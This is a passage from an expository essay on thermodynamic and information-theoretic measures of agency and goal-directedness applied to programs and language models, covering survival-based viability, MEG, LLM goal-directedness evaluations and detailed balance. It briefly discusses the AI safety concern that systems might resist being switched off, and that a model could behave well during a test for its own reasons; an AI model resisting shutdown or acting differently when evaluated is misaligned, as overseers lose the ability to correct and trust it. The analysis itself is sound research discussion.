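Even the energy that varies with the conversations can be hard to divide between them. Suppose, for example, that a circuit processes a number from a conversation coaching a car buyer, then a number from another coaching a car seller. The energy it uses depends on how the two numbers differ, so the heat from the switch depends on both conversations.

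Large models pose the opposite problem because they don't fit on one card. A model with 400 billion 16-bit weights needs 800 gigabytes for its weights alone, which would fill eight 100-gigabyte cards. Engineers therefore split such a model across many cards, which is called sharding. In one common arrangement, each card holds a strip of every table of weights. For each layer, every card computes part of the result, and the cards exchange their parts before starting the next layer. Each card's next state depends on numbers from the others, so the contents of a single card don't have closed dynamics. The decoding map for the model's state has to cover all the cards.

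Closure gives a more useful boundary here than the edge of a card. Rosas and colleagues mention a machine that consists of two independent machines side by side. Each has its own states and inputs, and each has closed dynamics. Conversations in a batch are much like this. The next token in one conversation depends on that conversation's text and the weights, but not on what other users have written. The separation isn't always perfect. On many systems, the number of conversations in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them, so one user's request can occasionally change a word in another user's answer.

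However, closure doesn't pick out a single agent. One conversation is approximately closed, but so is any group of conversations, including the entire batch. Rosas and colleagues find that closed descriptions generally form a hierarchy, with finer ones nested inside coarser ones. The agent might be the model in one conversation, the model in all its conversations or the whole service. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method begins by dividing the world into a system and its environment, but 50 conversations share one set of weights. If each conversation is a system, either the weights belong to all 50 systems at once, or they belong to the environment, which then contains most of what determines each conversation's behaviour.

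Logical entropy is easier to divide than heat. If the conversations are statistically independent, the entropy of their joint logical state is the sum of their separate entropies, so one can in principle calculate each conversation's share and the minimum heat released by erasing it under Landauer's principle. The inner entropy, however, belongs to silicon that all the conversations share. Some services also process a conversation's prompt on one group of cards and generate the answer on another. A single reply may use sixteen cards, each serving dozens of other people at the same time.

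## Restating the survival criterion over program states

One chip can serve dozens of conversations and one model can occupy dozens of chips, so we can learn little about any program from whether its chip survives. The obvious alternative is to ask whether the program survives. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method allows this, since much of it works for any dynamical system. In one respect a program suits their mathematics better than a cell does. They assume a finite number of separate states. A physicist usually has to construct these by coarse-graining, but a program has them as soon as someone has fixed the decoding map.

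### A process that has to find work

The following example is an illustration, not a result of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's. A process, or running program, lives on a rented computer. A client posts a paid job on site A or site B with equal probability, and the process has time to visit only one. One bit in its memory records which site has the job. If the process finds the job, it keeps running; otherwise, the operator stops it and sets its whole memory to zero.

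Suppose that a process still running at the end of the period is equally likely to be in any of 8 logical states, depending on what the job was. A dead process is always in a ninth state, the blank one. If a fraction s of the processes survive, the entropy at the end is

S = h(s) + s S_live + (1 − s) S_dead

Here h(s) is the uncertainty about whether a given process is alive, S_live is the entropy of a live process (3 bits), and S_dead is the entropy of a dead one (zero).

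When every process has the correct location of its job, all of them survive and the entropy is 3 bits. To measure the value of this information, we scramble it by pairing processes and job locations at random. Half of the processes then go to the wrong site and die. The uncertainty about which ones died is 1 bit, and the surviving half contributes 1.5 bits, for a total of 2.5 bits.

The original criterion defines viability as negative entropy, so viability is −3 bits with the knowledge and −2.5 bits without it. The knowledge therefore has a value of −0.5 bits. By this measure the process would be better off without the knowledge of where its job is, although only that knowledge keeps it running.

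A process that used its knowledge to avoid the job would score very well. Every such process would die, leaving all their memories blank and the entropy at zero. Scrambling the knowledge would save half of them and raise the entropy to 2.5 bits, so the knowledge would have a value of +2.5 bits even though it led to their deaths.

The size of the error depends on how much unpredictable data the live process has in its memory. The value of the knowledge is 1 − S_live/2, so a process with a gigabyte of such data would seem to lose about four billion bits by finding its job. With only 4 live states, the value is zero, and so is the amount of semantic information, because scrambling the location of the job would not change the entropy.

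### Why a dead cell gives the opposite sign

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation of an agent looking for food, death adds 100 bits of entropy. If a dead process also had 100 bits of entropy, and everything else stayed the same, scrambling would raise the total entropy from 3 bits to 52.5. The value of the knowledge would then be +49.5 bits, which has the expected sign.

Real organisms are like this because their order needs upkeep. A living cell keeps its molecules within a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements by pumping ions across its membrane and replacing damaged proteins. When it stops, spontaneous diffusion and chemical reactions move the molecules into the other arrangements.

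The process has only one dead state, and the operator has to put it there by wiping it. The wipe doesn't break the second law, because erasing three random bits sends at least three bits of entropy into the surroundings. But the viability function includes only the system's own entropy, so the entropy that the wipe exports doesn't lower viability.

The result also depends on what the operator does with a process's memory after the process dies. Suppose the process has ten bits of memory and occupies 8 of the 1,024 possible patterns while it runs. When it dies, the operator gives the memory to other programs without wiping it, and they may leave any of the remaining 1,016 patterns in it. A dead process now has almost 10 bits of entropy, and knowing where the job is has a value of about +4.5 bits, even though the process and the way it looks for work haven't changed.

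Adding the silicon's internal entropy doesn't help, because a chip may cool when a process ends, which lowers the chip's entropy and makes ending the process score even better.

### Counting survivors instead

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's other option, the probability of being in a viable state, is as easy to apply here as it was for the graphics card. For the two-site process it is just the probability that the process is still running:

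V = p(running at time τ)

Knowing where the job is raises the probability of survival from 0.5 to 1, so the knowledge has a value of 0.5. The only ways to coarse-grain two sites are to keep them apart or to merge them. Merging them halves the probability of survival, so the process needs the whole bit, and its semantic information is 1 bit.

The new function also gives sensible results when knowledge is imperfect. If the bit in memory is right 80% of the time, it carries about 0.28 bits of information about the job, and 80% of the processes survive instead of 50%. The table gives the value of perfect knowledge under each viability function.

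| What the process does with its knowledge | Negative entropy, memory wiped at death | Negative entropy, 100 bits at death | Probability of still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the job | −0.5 bits | +49.5 bits | +0.5 |
| Goes to the other site | +2.5 bits | −47.5 bits | −0.5 |

Only the value changes sign in this table. The *amount* of semantic information is 1 bit in all six cases, so ranking agents by amount would not reveal that negative entropy is higher when the process dies.

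### What the repair costs

The repair removes most of what made the criterion physical. Landauer's principle ties a viability measured in bits of physical entropy to a minimum amount of energy, but it sets no such minimum for a probability of survival. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 1 might take a great deal of energy or almost none, depending on the computer and the job.

The thermodynamic multiplier loses its meaning for the same reason. It originally compared one entropy with another, so a value of 1 marked the point where the benefit of the information equalled what it took to acquire it. In the two-site example the multiplier is now 0.5 per bit, or 50 per bit if one measures survival in percentage points, so comparing it with 1 no longer shows whether the benefit was larger.

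If we brought joules back into the criterion by counting the electricity that a surviving process gets to use, the result would depend on the card's power draw. A 700-watt card uses about 2.5 million joules in an hour, while acquiring a bit takes 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the ratio would be enormous. It would halve if the same process moved to a card that used half the power, even though the process would still hold the same information and do the same things.

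The other loss is that somebody now has to decide which states count as running. If the operator saves unsuccessful processes to disk instead of deleting them, and a saved process counts as surviving, then every process survives regardless of what information it has, and the semantic information drops from 1 bit to zero. Similar questions come up when a process is paused or copied to another machine, or when its owner replaces it with a newer version that has the same name and customers.

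Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, but they want one that is defined for anything, whether a rock, a city or a galaxy, and negative entropy meets that requirement. They also suggest that in principle one might derive the function from the dynamics, for instance from the states in which the system and its environment eventually settle. That method would pick out the blank state, since a wiped process never leaves it, but for the same reason it would also pick out an endless loop and the final state of a program that has printed the right answer and stopped. An analyst who knew only the transitions between states couldn't tell which of the three processes had succeeded.

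### Programs that have no need to survive

Most programs are supposed to end. For example, a program might look for a lost file in two folders, each of which takes ten minutes to search, and then exit. It starts with correct information about which folder to try. After an hour it would have stopped running whether that information was correct or scrambled, so the information has a value of zero and the program has no semantic information.

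The result is worse after a quarter of an hour. Programs with correct information have found the file and exited, while half of those with scrambled information started in the wrong folder and are still running. Knowing where the file is therefore lowers the probability of survival by 0.5, the same amount as for the process that runs away from its job. Under this criterion, programs that are better at finding files seem more self-destructive.

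The two heater programs do no better as long as their power is secure, because both run indefinitely whatever the thermometer reads.

The value of the readings can differ between the two programs if survival depends on the room. Suppose the programs control rooms in many climates, and each tenant deletes the program if the room is uncomfortable. Accurate readings help the original program survive, because with another room's readings it would heat some warm rooms and fail to heat some cold ones. The inverted program is deleted when its readings are accurate and sometimes survives when they are scrambled. The readings therefore have a positive value for the original program and a negative value for the inverted one. These signs depend on what the tenants want. If the tenants ran cold stores and deleted any program that kept a room at 20 °C, accurate readings would get the original program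 deleted.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipate the objection that a viability function is just another goal chosen from outside. They answer that an agent pursuing any goal over time almost always has to continue existing in order to succeed. Viability would then be a requirement that nearly all goals share.

A program has to keep running to achieve nearly any goal, so its need to keep running can't show which goal it has. A chess program that crashes on move ten loses, and a heater control program that has stopped can't hold any temperature. The same idea appears in AI safety, where researchers worry that systems with quite different goals might all resist being switched off. The original heater program and the inverted one both need to keep running, as does a chess program that plays to lose.

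The condition is also weaker for programs than for animals. A dead animal can't finish what it was doing, but a program can save its result to a file, hand the rest of the work to another program or start its own replacement before it exits. Even when a program must keep running to reach its goal, the information it needs for the goal may be unrelated to what it needs to keep running. A chess program has to know where the pieces are to play well, but it will keep running even if it gets them wrong. So the reply gives good reason to expect capable agents to protect themselves, but it doesn't justify using self-protection to measure agency.

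### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Some criteria that apply to programs leave out survival. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, define meaning through an agent's predictions of its environment. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, require that the way a system transforms its inputs can change with its own activity. Neither criterion refers to a goal, so they can't distinguish the heater programs, which have fixed rules and differ only in what they do to the room.

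MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from goals instead, quantifying Dennett's intentional stance with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The analyst chooses a decision and a utility function, which scores the outcomes. MEG measures how much better the analyst can predict the decision by assuming that it serves the utility function than by guessing at random.

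The prediction has to allow for agents that are not very competent. For every average score that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision d in situation s, this has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility and the sum runs over the possible decisions d′. The number β says how strongly the behaviour favours good outcomes. At zero the behaviour is random, and as β grows it approaches the best possible. MEG comes from the β that fits best:

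MEG = max over β of the average of [ log π_β(d | s) − log (1/n) ]

with n the number of possible decisions.

Their first example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which has the same structure as the two-site process. The utility here is 1 for finding the job and −1 for missing it. A process that always finds the job is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is log 2 (0.69 nats, or 1 bit). For a process that finds it 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2 and the MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

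These equal the amounts of semantic information, because in this symmetrical example both measures depend only on how much the process's choice depends on where the job is. If the operator decides to keep the process running whatever it finds, its semantic information falls to zero, but its MEG for finding the job stays at 1 bit. The file-searching program, whose semantic information was zero or less despite its competence, also has a MEG of 1 bit for choosing the right folder first.

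MEG rules out the trivial explanation that a system values every outcome at zero, because that utility predicts only random behaviour and so has a MEG of zero. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has no goal-directedness toward anything it can't affect. A program that reads an outdoor thermometer and controls nothing therefore has a MEG of zero with respect to the outdoor temperature, however much its output changes.

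For the heater programs, the utility could be 1 if the room moves toward 20 °C after a reading and −1 if it moves away. The original program always chooses the better setting and scores 1 bit per reading. The inverted program always chooses the worse setting and also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative and consistent failure is as predictable as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would give the two programs opposite scores, +1 and −1.

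Calculating these quantities requires knowing how the heater affects the room and running different policies there, because MEG can't be computed from a record of past behaviour alone. The chip's temperature and power draw aren't needed. In effect, the measure formalizes what an observer in the room would have done anyway.

### How much depends on the analyst

If nobody knows the utility function, a computer can search for the one that gives the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, its MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. Both values fell close to zero as the moves became mostly random.

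Easy goals had lower scores than hard ones. Enlarging the goal from one square to four lowered an optimal agent's MEG for the actual reward from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would reach a large target by accident. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower utility that rewarded only those squares explained its route better than the real reward.

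The search can't consider every possible goal, because a program that prints "7" whatever happens is perfectly predictable on the hypothesis that it wants to print "7". MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would teach us little. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for causal models in general, where allowing any utility function would let any part of the system's mechanism count as an agent. The analyst can exclude the system's own actions from the utility or penalize complicated utilities, but either choice narrows the possible goals in advance.

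Scores are also hard to compare between systems. MEG adds up over decisions, so the heater program scores 1,000 bits over 1,000 readings, while the process that chooses a site once scores 1 bit. It makes more sense to read the score as the amount of evidence for a goal than as the strength of the goal.

### Capability and internal states

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it can't, rather than because the goal doesn't guide it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do if it used all its relevant abilities:

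GD = (actual − random) / (best with its abilities − random)

Suppose a process can identify the right site 80% of the time when that is its only task, but finds only 65% of its jobs when it also has to do other things. Random choice would find 50%, so its GD is (0.65 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.50), or 0.5. A process that did worse than random would have a negative GD.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in spring 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings but could be used any number of times. Most models measured less carefully when building a tower than when they only had to estimate a height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. None of the scores depended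 on whether a model kept running after it finished its tower.

Both measures rely on behaviour, and a system could behave well during a test for its own reasons. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside the model as well as at its behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through a grid of walls to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

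They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's planned moves. The model's behavior was broadly consistent with that map. This is evidence about goals at the computational level, and it comes from the program's states as well as its effects. However, the researchers had to know which square was the goal before they could look for it in the activations.

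### The job or the running

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its run looks the same in each case. They conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well some formal model fits a system.

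The two-site process goes where the job is, the job pays, and the payment keeps it running. Its MEG is 1 bit for each of these outcomes, so the score can't show whether the process is seeking work, money or its own continuation. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, MEG is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. The process can therefore never appear more directed toward surviving than toward finding the job.

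An experimenter could separate them by telling the process that its upkeep is paid for the year and watching whether it still goes to the site with the job. A process that planned for its own survival might stop looking for jobs. One with a fixed rule to visit whichever site is recorded in its memory would carry on as before, which would show that its survival had been a side effect of its work. This test would go beyond MEG as it stands, because a MEG score applies to the conditions under which it was measured, and MacDermott and colleagues leave changed conditions to later work.

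## Free energy and irreversibility without heat

The formula that MacDermott and colleagues use for imperfect decision-makers comes from physics. In a body at temperature T, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). If one replaces −E with a utility and 1/kT with a number β, the formula describes choices. Other theories similarly apply free energy, work or the second law to decisions, words or whole texts. The equations remain true wherever their assumptions hold, but their quantities may be unrelated to physical energy.

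### The free energy of a decision

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent picks the best option, however long it takes to find. An antelope that compared every escape route would probably die before it finished. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, therefore subtract a penalty for deliberation from the benefit of the chosen option.

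They start with default behaviour p₀, the probabilities with which the agent would act if it didn't think at all. Thinking changes p₀ into p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the options depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, that less probable options cost more to reach, and that costs add up over stages. Picking one of eight equally likely options must then cost as much as halving the options three times. Only a logarithm behaves like this, and the agent's best behaviour maximizes

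F[p] = E[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

Here E[U] is the expected utility, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in the mismatch cost. Apart from its sign, F is the free energy that a physical system minimizes on its way to equilibrium, with utility in place of negative energy and 1/β in place of kT. (The free energy principle uses the name for a different, statistical quantity.)

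To find the maximum, define

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

Solving this for U and substituting it into F gives

F[p] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so for positive β the best behaviour is p*.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with utilities 1 and 0, an even prior and β = 2. It chooses the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Moving from 50% to 88% requires 0.33 nats of information, equivalent to 0.16 units of utility at this β, so F is 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72. Always choosing the better action would require 0.69 nats and give an F of only 0.65. If the utilities are swapped, the agent chooses the other action 88% of the time, which still requires 0.33 nats.

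Whether those 0.33 nats require any energy depends on the device. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun expect a physical cost because any real decision-maker is a physical system. In their example, pushing a molecule in a box into a fraction p of the volume takes at least kT ln(1/p) of work. If the molecule's position represented the choice, 0.33 nats would take at least 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. But they apply the same formula to setting a coin, a door or a train, each requiring a different and larger amount of work per bit, and they allow the cost to be "in dollars, time or any arbitrary scale of effort". In a program, β is usually a stored number. Changing it from 2 to 20 makes the choice nearly certain, but the chip carries out the same multiplications as before.

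The link to energy is closer if β reflects how long the agent searches. Suppose it draws options at random and keeps the best one so far. With two equally likely options, three draws include the better one with probability 7/8, which is about the probability of choosing it at β = 2. Each further draw raises β by about 0.7. Ortega and Braun prove more generally that β can play the role of the number of draws. Each draw uses energy, but one chip may use ten times as much per draw as another and make the same choices. An agent that keeps the *worst* option so far has a negative β but needs just as many draws.

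Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses an expression of the same form to train language models. Developers adjust a model to earn higher scores from a second model that predicts people's preferences, and they subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. This discourages odd text that happens to score well. The penalty's coefficient corresponds to 1/β here, although programmers often call the coefficient itself β. If two answers were equally likely at first, have scores of 1 and 0, and the coefficient is 0.5, the ideal probabilities are again 88% and 12%. Reversing the scores trains the opposite preference with the same penalty. A training step takes about the same computation whether the penalty is large or small, so the penalty doesn't limit how much electricity training uses.

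The formula still predicts behaviour when nothing is measured in joules. The odds of choosing one action over another are the prior odds times exp(β × the difference in utility). Doubling the difference in utility in the example should therefore raise the odds from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1. If an agent's choices don't change in this way, it isn't making this trade-off with a constant β and those utilities.

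### Irreversibility on a ring

A physicist watching a film of a dissipating system can often tell whether it is running backwards. One can apply the same test to a list of program states. A process obeys detailed balance if, in its steady state, every step happens as often as its reverse:

π(x) P(y|x) = π(y) P(x|y)

where π(x) is the long-run share of time in state x and P(y|x) is the probability of moving from x to y. The average log-ratio measures how far a process departs from this:

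Σ π(x) P(y|x) log [π(x) P(y|x) / (π(y) P(x|y))]

Suppose a program moves around a ring of three states, going forward with probability 0.9 and backward with probability 0.1. By symmetry, it spends a third of its time in each state. A forward step contributes ln 9, or 2.20 nats, and a backward step contributes −2.20. The average is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats per step. A program that circles the other way scores the same. A program that finds a target and hovers near it, making each step as often as its reverse, scores zero, so aimless circling would score higher than a successful search.

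In some systems this number is also a lower bound on physical entropy production. The system must be in a steady state under constant outside conditions, and its steps must come from contact with surroundings at definite temperatures, so that moving from y to x is the true physical reverse of moving from x to y. The description must also include any velocity that matters. A frictionless flywheel passes three marks in the same order forever but produces no entropy, because its true reverse is a wheel spinning the other way. A protein driven through three shapes by a steady supply of fuel could meet the conditions. Ignoring the protein's finer details can only lower the log-ratio, so at 1.76 nats a step and 300 kelvin the protein would dissipate at least 7.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules a step.

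In a post on the Alignment Forum, Daniel C divides a system's microstates into cells and defines the probability of moving from one cell to another as the share of the first cell's volume that flows into the second. These probabilities get their physical meaning from the laws of motion, which are reversible and preserve volume. If the next cell depends only on the present one, the system is a Markov chain, and a short proof from probability theory shows that its average entropy production can't be negative. The proof holds for any Markov chain, so a game of snakes and ladders also obeys this "second law", even though it doesn't have to produce heat.

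A clocked chip doesn't meet the conditions. The voltage on its clock line rises and falls on a schedule, and reversing a step means running that schedule backwards. The reverse probability should therefore be calculated under the reversed schedule, not from how often a program returns from state 2 to state 1 under the normal one. Under the normal schedule, a counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 0 and never steps back has an infinite log-ratio of forward to reverse probability. Yet the counter loses no information, so the minimum heat it must release under Landauer's principle is zero.

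Including the clock and the power supply in the system would make outside conditions constant. But a quartz clock keeps time by vibrating, and the list of program states leaves out its velocity. Even if a bound held for the whole machine, 1.76 nats would account for a negligible part of the several joules that a large language model can use per token.

### Language models near detailed balance

A language model produces its tokens in a fixed order, but its successive answers can go back and forth between states. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, gave a model one state, took its answer as the next state and counted the transitions. Each state was a whole answer, which is a much coarser description than the list of tokens.

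In Song and colleagues' first task, the states were words whose letters add up to 100, with A = 1 and Z = 26. Given one such word, the model had to supply another. In 20,000 attempts each, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five. They also started 100 chains of ten steps from different words. The word ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's.

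GPT-5 Nano's output was varied enough to test detailed balance directly. If detailed balance holds, going around any loop of three words is equally likely in either direction. (On the ring above, a full turn forward is 729 times as likely as a full turn back.) In 140 loops, the probabilities for the two directions agreed to within the sampling error.

A second task used a more elaborate program that looked for a formula to fit a set of data, with several language models proposing the formulas. Its record contains 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. Under detailed balance, one can give each state a potential V such that

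log [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = β (V(f) − V(g))

Song and colleagues fitted the potentials and calculated the correlation r between the two sides. They compared r with a floor, from data with randomly reassigned destinations, and a ceiling, from data simulated to obey detailed balance.

| States | Pairs tested | Floor | Measured r | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
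| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Meaningless strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Two more tasks gave 0.79 and 0.84, but from only 15 and 7 pairs. The meaningless strings served as a control, and their loops clearly failed the test. Song and colleagues describe the results as a tendency toward detailed balance, which seems fair because every measured value is below its ceiling.

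The correlation covers only pairs of formulas with transitions in both directions. Another 18,935 pairs had transitions in only one direction, which is where strong irreversibility would show up. Most of these pairs had only a single transition, so the lack of a reverse transition may be due to chance. Song and colleagues checked them against a looser inequality, which mostly held. They also left out steps in which the model repeated its input, and they derived the potentials from the same data they used for the test, although the floor allows for that.

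They did not measure heat, and the results wouldn't predict any. A process that obeys detailed balance exactly has a log-ratio irreversibility of zero, yet the chips that ran these models gave off heat with every token. The potential does predict other transitions. If the model goes from f to g four times as readily as it returns, and from g to h three times as readily, it should go from f to h twelve times as readily as from h to f.

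A model tends to move toward answers with a lower potential, which might reflect a goal or only a habit. In one task, every word whose letters add up to 100 followed the instruction equally well, so Claude's preference for ATTITUDE served no purpose given in the prompt. Once Claude reached ATTITUDE, it mostly got stuck there, and 3,480 of 3,542 recorded attempts to leave produced an invalid word or ATTITUDE again. In the other task, formulas with a low potential didn't necessarily fit the data better.

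### Work when the surroundings change

An agent may be well adapted to its surroundings until they change. Physics has exact results, called fluctuation theorems, for systems that an outside change pushes out of equilibrium. Hack, Gottwald and Braun (2022), in *Jarzyski's equality and Crooks' fluctuation theorem for general Markov chains*, derive two of them without assuming any physics. For each environment, they take the distribution p in which the agent's behaviour would eventually settle and define the "energy" of a choice x as −(1/β) log p(x), plus any constant. Work is the change in energy when the environment changes and the choice stays the same. Heat is the change in energy when the choice changes. Jarzynski's equality then says that, averaged over many runs,

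⟨exp(−β(W − ΔF))⟩ = 1

where W is the work and ΔF is the difference in free energy between the last environment and the first.

Suppose many copies of a program choose between site A, which gives a utility of 1, and site B, which gives 0. With β = 2, 88% have settled on A. The two utilities then suddenly swap. The free energy stays the same, because there is still one good site and one bad one. The work is +1 for copies at A, which lose 1, and −1 for copies at B, which gain 1. The average of exp(−2W) is 0.88 × e⁻² + 0.12 × e², which is 1, as the equality requires. The average work is 0.76, which equals the average utility the copies lose by not having adapted yet.

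The work in this example is measured in units of payment, not joules. The result would be the same if the copies preferred the site that pays less. An earlier paper, *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (2013), used a similar equality to measure how much a decision-maker loses when its environment changes faster than it can respond.

Crooks' theorem, which is more detailed, compares the probability of doing work w with the probability of doing −w when the environments come in reverse order. For this theorem, Hack and colleagues also require that each step obey detailed balance and that the agent start out adapted to the environment of its first step. In their three-state example, which breaks the second condition, the theorem fails for every value of w. Physicists often avoid this condition by calculating work differently in the two directions. *Order-theoretic models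 for decision-making* (2024) calculates it the same way in both, so that the quantities keep a meaning for decisions.

People seem to roughly follow these theorems. In *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning*, Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues (2022) used a task in which the cursor moves at a changing angle to the hand. They compared each participant's movements during adaptation with their fully adapted behaviour, and found the movements "generally consistent" with the predictions. The equality follows from the definitions for a broad class of Markov chains, so a clear failure would have suggested that people's adjustments don't form such a chain (perhaps because they remember more than the last trial), not that a law of physics had been broken.

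### The entropy of a single memory

Algorithmic thermodynamics, which Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter have developed, keeps a closer connection to energy. Shannon entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so the entropy of a memory seems to depend on what an observer knows about it. Daniel C objects that a change in someone's beliefs about a memory shouldn't change how much work it can do. Algorithmic thermodynamics instead uses the Kolmogorov complexity of the memory's contents, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them.

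Suppose a 100-gigabyte memory contains the binary digits of π. A short program can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is very low. A computer could in principle clear the memory by calculating the digits again and subtracting them, releasing almost no heat. If the memory instead contains incompressible random bits, clearing it must release at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ joules at 300 kelvin. This minimum holds as long as each logical state has the same number of microstates. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends somewhat on the choice of programming language.

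Daniel C uses the theory to analyse optimization, which he describes as steering many possible starting states into a few final ones. This lowers the entropy of whatever the agent is steering, and he finds three ways to do so without breaking the second law:

- The agent can release the entropy into its surroundings as waste heat.
- It can move the entropy into its own memory. Maxwell's demon does this when it sorts gas molecules with a small door and keeps a record of where each one came from.
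- It can use information it already shares with the system. If the agent and the system hold the same random bit, the agent can clear the system's copy without heat by consulting its own.

Both heater programs optimize in the first way. Suppose the 256 equally likely readings from the Landauer calculation are the room's possible starting temperatures. The original program always brings the room to about 20 °C, which removes all 8 bits of uncertainty. The inverted program leaves the room at either 5 °C or 30 °C, which removes 7.19 bits. By this measure the inverted program is nearly as good an optimizer as the original. The two programs also have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because the inverted one only adds a very short instruction to flip the last bit.

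### Making unlikely outcomes likely

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, looks at outcomes that would rarely happen by themselves. The analyst chooses a passive baseline P₀ and a set V of outcomes that are both rare under P₀ and valid for the task. The system's score is its "lift":

(P(V) − P₀(V)) / P₀(V)

Suppose one room in 50 would be close to 20 °C if its heater switched on and off at random. The original program makes nearly every room comfortable, so its lift is about 49, while the inverted program's is −1. The measure distinguishes the two programs only because the analyst counted comfortable rooms as valid. If the analyst had counted rooms at 5 °C as valid instead, the inverted program could have scored higher.

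Chattopadhyay proves that a large lift requires P to be very different from P₀. In the heater example, KL(P‖P₀) must be at least ln 50, or 3.9 nats. If P₀ were the equilibrium distribution of a gas, moving the gas to P would take at least kT of work per nat. This minimum does not apply when P₀ is a baseline of randomly switched heaters.

One of Chattopadhyay's examples is a Maxwell's demon that lowers the entropy of a gas by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. Its lift is about 10³¹⁴⁶, and at 300 kelvin the second law requires it to release at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of heat somewhere. In his text example, the baseline picks at random from an estimated 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences, of which he assumes about 10 million are exceptionally good. He assumes an expert human writer produces one of these almost every time, for a lift of about 5 × 10¹⁴. GPT-5's lift is an eighth of that, because its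 prose had an estimated 0.74 bits of entropy per character against 0.77 for a collection of older books, a difference of 3 bits over 100 characters. Over 200 characters, the same difference per character would make its lift a sixty-fourth of the human writer's. None of the text figures involves energy, and Chattopadhyay says the entropy terms in his theory aren't a complete physical balance.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) includes energy by dividing the useful information a system gains by the work it dissipates while learning. In the paper's toy example, a hidden bit determines which of two actions is correct. An agent that learns this bit at the Landauer limit dissipates 16 kT ln 2 over eight trials and scores 1/16. An agent that also memorizes an irrelevant bit dissipates 24 kT ln 2 and scores 1/24. A graphics card that used one joule to learn the same bit would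 score about 3 × 10⁻²¹, and a card that used half the energy would score twice as high for learning the same bit.

An agent that learned the hidden bit and then always chose the wrong action would also score 1/16. Djordjevic's separate measure, adaptive reach, would distinguish this agent from the successful one. Adaptive reach is a system's average success across many environments, so it requires a standard of success, which he writes that physics alone can't supply. For a living thing the standard might be survival, while for an artificial system it may be a goal that someone else has specified.

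## Who keeps the program running

A bacterium falls apart if it stops feeding and repairing itself, so its way of living gives it a standard of success. A program doesn't have to do either, because people pay for its electricity and replace its hardware when it breaks. Abbott says computer science has exiled itself to a "world of free energy", meaning energy that software gets without working for it, not the free energy of thermodynamics. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that current programs can't be agents, however well they perform.

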